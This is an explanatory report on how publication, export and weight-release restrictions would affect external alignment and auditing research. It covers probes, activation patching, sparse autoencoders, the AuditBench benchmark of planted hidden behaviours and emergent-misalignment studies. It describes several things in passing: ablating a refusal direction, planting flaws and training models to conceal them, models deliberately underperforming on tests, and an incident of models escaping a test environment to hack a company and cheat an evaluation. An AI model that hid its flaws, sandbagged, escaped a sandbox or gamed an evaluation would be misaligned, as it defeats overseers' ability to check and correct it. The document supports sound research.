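# How publication restrictions would affect external AI alignment and auditing research

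## External alignment research and the kinds of publication restriction

Alignment research is the study of how to build and run AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. The companies that develop the leading models do much of this research, but a good part happens elsewhere. External researchers rely on models they can open up and examine, methods that others have published, and permission to run tests and report the results. A government or a company can withhold any of these. Rules that limit the spread of AI models or research, usually for national security reasons, therefore also affect the people who look for faults in those models.

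External research means alignment, interpretability, red-teaming or evaluation work by people who do not work for the developer of the model they study. Universities, non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, government institutes and independent researchers all do it. Applications to a grant programme called the Alignment Project give a rough idea of how many people want to do this work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests AI models, reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It funded 60 of them. The winners include LawZero (a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio), a team of economists from Yale and MIT, and a Stanford group that wants to make model training more predictable. External researchers may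 still receive money from AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both back the programme, and OpenAI, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, justified its $7.5 million grant by arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe.

Some of this work hardly needs a leading model. The economists from Yale and MIT study rules and incentives for AI systems, and could probably continue with pen and paper if every company stopped giving outsiders access to its models. Three other kinds of work depend much more on models.

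Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model as it produces an output. A researcher might feed a model several hundred true and several hundred false sentences, record its internal activity on each, and look for a pattern that separates the two sets. Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. Before Claude Fable 5 launched in 2026, UK AISI, the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards across a very broad range of requests. Third-party evaluation is testing by a body other than the developer or its customers. Evaluators typically want to know whether a model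 could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. Apollo Research and UK AISI both had less than a week to evaluate an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. A model is closed if only its developer holds the weights. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the leading US companies have traditionally kept their models closed, running them on their own servers and selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs. A model has open weights if its developer has published them, so that anyone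 can download, run and alter the model.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets a somewhat stricter standard. It defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (which splits text into units), a full description of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. With these, a researcher can see how likely the model rated every possible next word, while a chat user sees only the words it produced. Open-weight models are rarely open in every respect, however, because developers often withhold the training data and training code. Without those, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), outsiders cannot reproduce the training from start to finish.

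The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that publishing weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. This is a danger, but it also means that a later ban would leave researchers with every model they had already downloaded. They would lose access to new models, and the loss would grow as their old ones fell further behind the closed models that matter most. According to the same report, leading open-weight models are currently less than a year behind leading closed ones.

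An outsider's level of access to a model is separate from whether the public can download it. Black-box access lets a person only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also read and change the model's weights and internal activity, including by training it further on new examples. Charnock and colleagues place grey-box access between the two, for example seeing the probabilities behind each word. A company can give a chosen evaluator some white-box tools through a special interface without releasing the weights, but this is uncommon. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

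Michaelov and colleagues examined which kinds of scientific conclusions about language models researchers can draw from closed models and which from open-weight ones. A closed model is enough to show that something is possible. For example, one successful jailbreak proves that the safeguard can fail. Researchers can use a closed model to measure how often it misbehaves, or to compare it with another model, only in principle, because the company can change it without notice and adds filters and hidden instructions that researchers cannot separate from the model itself. They cannot use a closed model to explain behaviour by its internal mechanisms. An open-weight model is suitable for all of these purposes, though explaining its mechanisms sometimes also requires the training data or code.

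### From a model to a checked result

An external researcher needs a model, a method and permission before running an experiment. The researcher then publishes the experiment, which lets other people check the result and build on it.

Researchers very often take their method, along with its code, from an earlier paper. Permission to use a model is easy to overlook because open weights come with a licence when they are downloaded. With a closed model, the company grants permission through its terms of use or a contract, which may cover both what researchers can try and what they can say afterwards. Information and time also matter. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators will miss fewer dangerous abilities if they know how the developer tested a model and have weeks with it instead of days.

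Closed models make results hard to check even when nobody has restricted publication. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can identify prime numbers, in which scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so no one can repeat the work. A researcher who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can still rerun tests on it.

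The last step in the chain matters most for safety, because a finding protects people only if developers use it. There is some evidence that they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its second update, reports that developers of closed models frequently adopt techniques and safety practices from work on open-weight models. Researchers also use published results as methods in later work, so a rule that stops a paper today can prevent an experiment two years later, in a group that never heard of the rule. Such losses are hard to count.

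### The kinds of restriction

A publication restriction is any rule or order that limits who may receive research results, code, data or weights. The main kinds apply at different points between the people who produce this material and those who receive it.

| Restriction | What happens under it | Link it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A government designates information as secret, and only people with clearance and a need to know may have it. | Publication and checking, and the supply of methods to anyone without clearance |
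| Export licence | Anyone who wants to send controlled goods, software or technical information to a foreign person or country needs the government's permission. | The model and the permission to use it, for foreign researchers and mixed teams |
| Prepublication review | A researcher must submit work to an authority or a company before publishing it. | Publication, through delay, cuts or refusal |
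| Ban on releasing weights | A developer may not publish the weights of certain models, or may do so only on conditions. | The model |
| Company secrecy | A developer decides to withhold weights, methods or results. | The model, the method and the permission |

Classification is formally the most drastic restriction, but classifying a document does not by itself prevent its publication. When the New York Times published the secret Pentagon Papers in 1971, the US government had to ask the courts to stop it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes from this that a government would also have to enforce any classification of AI research.

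US law treats giving controlled information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This is called a "deemed export", and it means a licence requirement can restrict what members of the same university laboratory share with each other. The US rules exclude published information and "fundamental research", but Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has pointed out that a company's confidential test results generally would not qualify for these exclusions. An evaluator with deep access under a confidentiality agreement therefore seems to have less protection than an academic who works on a public model.

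Restrictions on releasing weights can be conditional. In October 2025, the trade news site Biometric Update described a US bill that would bar developers from deploying the most compute-intensive models, including through open-source release, unless they joined a federal evaluation programme and provided code, data and weights on request. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

Companies already keep information secret without any law requiring it. Michaelov and colleagues observe that information about commercial models has become scarcer as their makers protect a competitive advantage. Any estimate of the harm from a new legal restriction has to exclude the effect of what companies already withhold.

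### Rules about research and rules about models

Some proposals would restrict research itself. The MIRI draft would prohibit certain research because better methods can make AI more capable without more computing power, and it suggests that governments start by restricting the publication and funding of such work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible review process in which high-risk organisations and researchers would submit their results to an authority, which would check them for restricted research, possibly with automated classifiers to save time. The effect of such rules on alignment work would depend on whether the definition of restricted research includes it.

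Other rules apply to models and affect researchers indirectly. In June 2026 the US government required a licence for any foreign person's access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, including outside researchers, because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Later, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Neither measure mentioned alignment research, and an exemption for safety papers would not have helped anyone who had lost access to a model.

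China's proposal of October 2026 combines the two kinds of restriction. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies but excluded any already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Xie and Huang (2026), reporting for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson as promising near-automatic licences for open-sourcing and no control on access through an API. The draft is therefore fairly lenient on models but stricter on some techniques, including AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which defensive security researchers also use. The leniency on models matters well beyond China because research institutions around the world have come to rely on Chinese open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a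 sign from Beijing that it could cut off their access.

### What a restriction would cost and what it would buy

The question is how much external work each kind of rule would stop, move or make worse, and how much safety the rule would add. Work stops when something it depends on has no substitute, as with interpretability research on a model whose weights no outsider can access. It moves when researchers take jobs at the developers, when projects shift to another country, or when a team switches to a surrogate model, an open model studied in place of a closed one in the hope that the findings carry over. It gets worse when researchers continue with less information or access. An evaluator with only black-box access can still write a report, but the report is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

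Restrictions might also prevent harm. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, write that careless release can spread an unsafe model everywhere and permanently, while excessive caution can delay safety research during a period when, if current models are low-risk, allowing that research does little harm. The assumption that current models are low-risk was easier to accept in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with their safeguards off broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a US AI company, to cheat on a security evaluation. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expects open-weight models to be capable of the same soon, and notes that people can remove their safeguards quickly.

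Yet the same incident shows what researchers would lose. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

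## What external researchers do with open model weights

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every word or piece of a word in the input. These lists are the model's internal activity. Anyone who has the weights can record the numbers, overwrite them while the model is running, or train the model further so that it produces different ones.

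### Training a probe

A probe is a simple formula that classifies what a model is processing from its internal activity alone. To build one that separates true sentences from false ones, researchers take the activity at one layer, average the lists for the true sentences, average the lists for the false ones, and subtract:

d = (average for true) − (average for false)

For a new sentence with activity x, the researchers multiply x and d number by number and add up the results, written x·d. The probe classifies the sentence as true if this total is higher than the total for the point halfway between the two averages.

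Suppose a model had only two numbers per layer, and the averages were (4, 1) for true sentences and (2, 3) for false ones. Then d, the difference between the averages, is (2, −2). The halfway point is (3, 2), which scores 3×2 − 2×2 = 2, so the threshold is 2. A new sentence with activity (5, 2) scores 10 − 4 = 6, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as true.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) built probes this way from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews and tested them on 500 others. The probes averaged 89.5% accuracy across eleven open models, compared with 50% for guessing.

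A successful probe shows that the information is somewhere in the activity, but the model might not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activity and watch the output. Armstrong and colleagues computed d from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they added d to the activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the model refused 99% of harmless requests. Removing d made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Most of the models had refused more than 85% of them before, and afterwards they refused 19% on average.

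### Swapping activity between two runs

Activation patching finds which parts of a model cause an output. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activity at one layer and one word with the saved activity. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the activity there carries information about which city to name. Repeating this for every layer and word shows where the information travels.

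The usual measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "Paris" minus the logarithm of the probability of "Rome":

share restored = (patched − Colosseum) ÷ (Eiffel − Colosseum)

If the log-odds are 4 on the Eiffel Tower run and −2 on the Colosseum run, the difference is 6. A swap that raises the log-odds from −2 to 2.5 restores 4.5 ÷ 6, or 75%, of that difference. A swap elsewhere that raises them only to −1.7 restores 5%, so the researcher would look for the cause in other places.

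*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) gives a formula for how an internal change affects a model's output. If z is the activity after the last layer, the log-odds equal z·v, where v is a fixed vector derived from the weights. A change Δz therefore shifts the log-odds by Δz·v, which depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Even a very large change has no effect on the log-odds if it is at right angles to v. Some APIs let customers calculate the log-odds, but only someone with the weights can see z and v separately.

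### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

Auditing tools are hard to grade on ordinary models because nobody knows which flaws those models have, so researchers plant a flaw themselves.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) chose 14 hidden behaviours to plant in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. They planted each behaviour in two ways, fine-tuning the model either on 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. The resulting models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team used two methods to train them not to, which produced 56 models in total.

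An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the flawed model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped on some models but never matched the best black-box tools. On the models with stronger training against confessing, the internal tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

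This weakens the argument that auditors need weights to look inside a model. But Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which human auditors with black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The flaws they planted in their own models are also narrow, and may be easier to detect from internal activity than flaws that arise on their own. And the team needed weights to train the flawed models for the comparison. Five of the authors work at Anthropic, but the team used open models and released all 56 that it trained, so anyone can repeat the work.

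### How much research needs weights

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has tried to measure how researchers use open models. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) chose eight families of open models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen, and searched for papers that named them in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, about 550 in total. In 258 of these (242 without duplicates), researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found 137 that used one. They sorted all the uses they found into eight kinds.

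| Use | What researchers do | Needs weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Study its weights, internal activity or architecture | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink it so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Alter it in some other way | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Extend its general knowledge with a lot of new text | Yes | 8% |
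| Combination | Merge it with other models | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular chips | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Send inputs and read outputs | No | Not counted |

Five of the eight uses always require model weights, and two usually do. Roughly 70 papers examined a model's internals, a category that includes probes and activation patching. Planting a flaw in a model is a form of fine-tuning.

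The papers on closed models were much less varied. In 129 of the 137, researchers only sent prompts. In the other eight, which Miller and colleagues found only through a targeted search, researchers fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's API. That API accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data by default and reported only a few training metrics. OpenAI had lowered the limit from one gigabyte during the CSET study. Still, API fine-tuning was enough to establish at least one important safety result, that a handful of malicious training examples can make GPT-3.5 Turbo much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

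Miller and colleagues selected papers that needed weights, so the 27% for examination in the table applies only to those papers, not to AI research as a whole, and can't be used to estimate how much research would stop without weights. The sample covers subjects from chemistry to chip efficiency and has no separate count for alignment. It ends in 2024 and includes no model released after April of that year, so it misses open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The division into eight uses has probably aged better than the percentages, because it depends mostly on what an API allows a customer to do.

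### The tools and models that researchers share

Many groups use tools that someone else has already built for a particular model, rather than starting from the bare weights. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of features, each ideally corresponding to something a person can name. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 3 models, and the company Goodfire has published a set for Llama 3.3 70B.

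Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's autoencoders on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. An investigating agent that could only chat with the model found the bias in 1 of 16 investigations. With the autoencoders it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about the right topic. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in plain language, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Petri, an open-source program that holds test conversations with a model and ranks the most worrying ones, works without access to the weights. Outsiders cannot build autoencoders or activation oracles for a closed model, because both require its weights.

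People now build mostly on Chinese open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing weights. The share of new fine-tuned or adapted models built on Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share built on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of US models in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 had reached 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for US models.

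These figures cover all users, and automated downloads inflate them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted at most one download per user per day and included image and speech models. By that count, China's lead among models created in the year to August 2025 was much smaller, at 17.1% of downloads against 15.8% for the United States. Researchers sometimes need a model's training data as well as its weights. The paper also found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

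Safety researchers seem to switch to new models more slowly than other users. The eleven models in the November 2026 paper by Armstrong and colleagues all date from 2024 and come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. AuditBench mainly uses a Llama model from December 2024, with a second set of flawed models built on Qwen 3. Limited hardware is probably one reason. Armstrong and colleagues ran everything on two graphics processors and had to compress the two largest models, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1.

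### Whether findings carry over to closed models

A researcher who finds something in Llama usually hopes that it is also true of Claude or GPT. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested whether findings carry over in this way, using eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families and three closed ones, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They gave each model 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds of its answers. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed, to see how much the answer depended on that sentence.

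For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The median r² was .718 for the answers but only .451 for the effects of deleting sentences. Between open and closed models, the medians were .669 for answers and .404 for deletions, and the lowest-scoring pair had an r² of .031 for deletions. Two models can therefore give the same answer while relying on different parts of the text.

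The contrast between answers and reasons is partly an effect of the method. Models look similar on answers if they merely separate the questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose answer was yes, the figures were .498 for answers and .428 for reasons. Where the answer was no, they were .407 for answers and .429 for reasons. So models may not agree much more on answers than on reasons, and their agreement on reasons is modest either way.

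Their measurements of internal activity, which cover only open models, suggest a cause. Deleting a sentence changed the activity of different models by similar amounts (r² of .843) but in different directions relative to v (.201). The direction helps determine whether the answer changes. The models also attended to the same words (.904), but these attention patterns explained almost none of the effects of deleting sentences. An auditor who saw two models attend to the same words could easily and wrongly conclude that they reason alike.

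Open-weight surrogates for closed models work better on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for guessing. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

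The team tested only short questions with a fixed set of answers, and did not test activation patching or sparse autoencoders. They also had to leave out Claude and GPT-5, which don't give users probabilities, so outsiders cannot use this method to check whether a surrogate for those models is any good.

Armstrong and colleagues present the best evidence on the other side. They took the refusal direction from one open model and translated it into the activity of another, using a formula they fitted on unlabelled prompts given to both. They did this for 100 pairs of models, and for 110 pairs with two other tools. When they fitted the formula on ordinary questions, the translated direction caused 54% as many refusals as the second model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%, while random directions achieved at most 1%. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter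 model worked on a 70-billion-parameter one.

Other attempts to move probes between models have had mixed results. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found that probes built from simple averages transferred best. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that transferred probes did 32.5% to 47.6% worse than probes built on the second model itself. Armstrong and colleagues think such failures often come from fitting the translation between models on the wrong kind of text. When they fitted their translation on school mathematics problems alone, it carried over only 2% of the refusal effect.

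These results are compatible with those of Chlenski and colleagues, because two models can represent harmfulness in corresponding ways and still weigh the sentences of a passage differently. A method that works on several open models therefore has a fair chance of working on a closed one, but an explanation of why Llama gave an answer is weak evidence about GPT. Fitting the translation requires access to the internal activity of both models. An outsider can develop a probe on Llama and publish it, but only a closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives white-box access, can transfer the probe to that model.

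### How far behind open models are

A surrogate is also less informative if it lacks the abilities that researchers want to study. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open model. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best US open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

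Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, finds a bigger gap in hacking skills, which matter a great deal to people who test for dangerous abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The difference may be because developers of open models tune them to tests they can see. These comparisons all leave out AI companies' unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

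### What a ban on new releases would leave

Because nobody can recall published weights, a ban on new releases would leave researchers with their old models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. An order to platforms such as Hugging Face could make old weights harder to find, and a cautious university might delete its copies if keeping them became illegal. (The US government considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).)

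The old models would quickly fall behind. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. If no better open model appeared anywhere for a year after that, the lag would reach about 15 months. A ban that only the United States enforced would have much less effect, as long as Chinese companies kept publishing and researchers could still download their models. If researchers could use only US models, they would immediately fall back by about three months.

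Old weights would still be enough for a lot of research. Armstrong and colleagues could have written their paper under a ban that began in January 2025. Researchers could keep testing whether a new kind of probe works, how fine-tuning damages safeguards, or which auditing tools find planted flaws. They could also repeat old experiments exactly and, to some extent, update an old model by continued pretraining. However, Miller and colleagues found continued pretraining in only 8% of the papers they examined, and suspect that the cost deters researchers.

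Researchers cannot use old weights to find out whether a result still holds in more capable models, or how new training methods and architectures change models' internal workings. Old weights are also poor evidence about behaviour that appears only as models improve. Sheshadri and colleagues had to train Llama 3.3 not to confess its flaws in order to imitate more capable models that might hide theirs without such training. Researchers can use a 2024 model to practise detecting concealment they trained into it, but to study concealment that develops on its own, they would need the weights of a model in which it happens.

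## How published methods spread, get reused and get checked

Researchers who reuse a method from an earlier paper also inherit that paper's mistakes, and first papers often overstate how well a method works or how general a finding is. The histories of sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment show who finds such mistakes and how long it takes.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a model's internal activity are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. In 2022, Anthropic researchers suggested a reason, which they called superposition. A model can store more features than it has numbers if each feature is a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders to find these directions. Given internal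 activity x, an autoencoder calculates:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The autoencoder learns M and b during training, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each entry of c is the strength of one feature, and the matching row of M is that feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Adding up the active features gives x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training makes this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

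Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths. Researchers choose α, and a higher value favours shorter lists of features. Suppose x is (3, 3). Rebuilding it from the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes a strength of 3 for each, or 6 in total. Rebuilding it from a single feature along (0.71, 0.71) takes a strength of about 4.2, so training favours the single feature.

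Cunningham and colleagues worked at organisations such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research, used two small open models and published their code. They scored their features with a method borrowed from OpenAI, in which a language model describes what a feature responds to and then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on new text. A few weeks later, on 4 October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied much the same idea to a one-layer model. A member of Cunningham's team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups had followed an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey and two colleagues, and that the overlap was a form of replication.

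Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, then replicated the Anthropic paper and found that the features that almost never activated all detected nearly the same direction, even when he retrained from a different random start. Four months after the original paper, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) offered the explanation that these features had never learned a useful direction and that training had pushed their weights into the same pattern. Anthropic also disclosed a bug in its code for "ghost gradients", a trick for reviving dead features, and reported that the trick made little difference on larger models. An outside researcher had followed advice from Anthropic and others, including the use of ghost gradients, to train the autoencoders released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

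More serious doubts came from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary probe did this almost perfectly, while probes built from autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar cases. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team cut back its autoencoder research and published its reasons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks. They had posted more hopeful results a few months earlier, and described the new ones in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* as "now substantially more negative".

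*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) compared normal sparse autoencoders with versions that had one part kept random or nearly random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making precise changes to a model's knowledge, while the normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while still reproducing about 71% of the variation.

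Standard scores therefore can't distinguish a good autoencoder from a partly random one. Autoencoders can still be useful, since Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent found a hidden bias much more often with them than with chat alone. But nobody published this check of the standard scores for almost two and a half years, although each autoencoder needed only about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Several of the check's authors work at HSE University in Moscow and used Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which export controls on open weights could have kept from them.

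### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including statements that it wanted to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

That June, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI confirmed the effect and also produced it with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and compared the model's features before and after this training. The feature with the strongest effect was one they associated with toxic characters. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations suppressed it. They also reported that training on 200 harmless examples could reverse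 the effect of the insecure code. Outside researchers had discovered the problem through fine-tuning, but only OpenAI could have run these experiments on GPT-4o's internals.

Several groups narrowed these claims in 2026. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave more broadly, so stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping 93% of the coding skill on average. This fix is less reliable under adversarial prompts, where the Qwen model that had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one.

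The two models with a consistent effect both have more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein suspect a size threshold. Any such threshold probably applies mainly to insecure code, because Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used bad financial advice to produce emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility varied widely. The two newest models were the least susceptible, though there was no steady trend from older to newer models.

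Rao and colleagues studied how easily a misaligned model recovers. At first, training on 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to be enough, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, so this does not refute OpenAI's result, but anyone who reports a rapid recovery now has to rule out unintended differences between the good and bad examples.

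In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same training content in different formats. Data written as code caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than data written as advice. They also tested an earlier claim that models trained on different bad data share one internal direction for misalignment. In the open model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it misbehave more. A developer that built a safeguard on the supposedly shared direction could therefore have made some models worse.

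### What a reader needs to check a result

These corrections depended on details that a summary of results would leave out.

| Material | Why a reader needs it | Loss if the authors withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | To see whether the authors chose favourable ones | Betley's team got 20% misaligned answers on eight questions picked afterwards, but 6% on 48 chosen in advance. Readers could not have seen the difference. |
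| Training data | To find accidental patterns and run variations | Li and colleagues could not have rewritten the same content in another format. |
| Code | To rerun the experiment and find bugs | Readers cannot reproduce an effect that comes from a bug the paper doesn't describe. |
| Scoring method | To see whether the grader is reliable | In Li and colleagues' check, human and AI scores had a correlation of only about 0.6. |
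| Exact model version | To repeat the test on the same model | A failed replication might only mean that the company has changed the model. |
| Weights, including copies saved during training | To study the model's internals and how behaviour develops | Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early, and had to try a lower learning rate instead. |

Companies often publish little of what outsiders need to check their safety claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company reporting that outside red-teamers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons. To judge that claim, readers need the test procedure and the reason for the danger threshold, and companies almost never publish either. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in April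 2026, it published a technical report, and UK AISI evaluated the model separately. But Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten academic alignment papers and found that none cited independent verification of its central claim. However, this was a small pilot with one person coding the papers, and a new paper is unlikely to cite a replication because others have had little time to do one.

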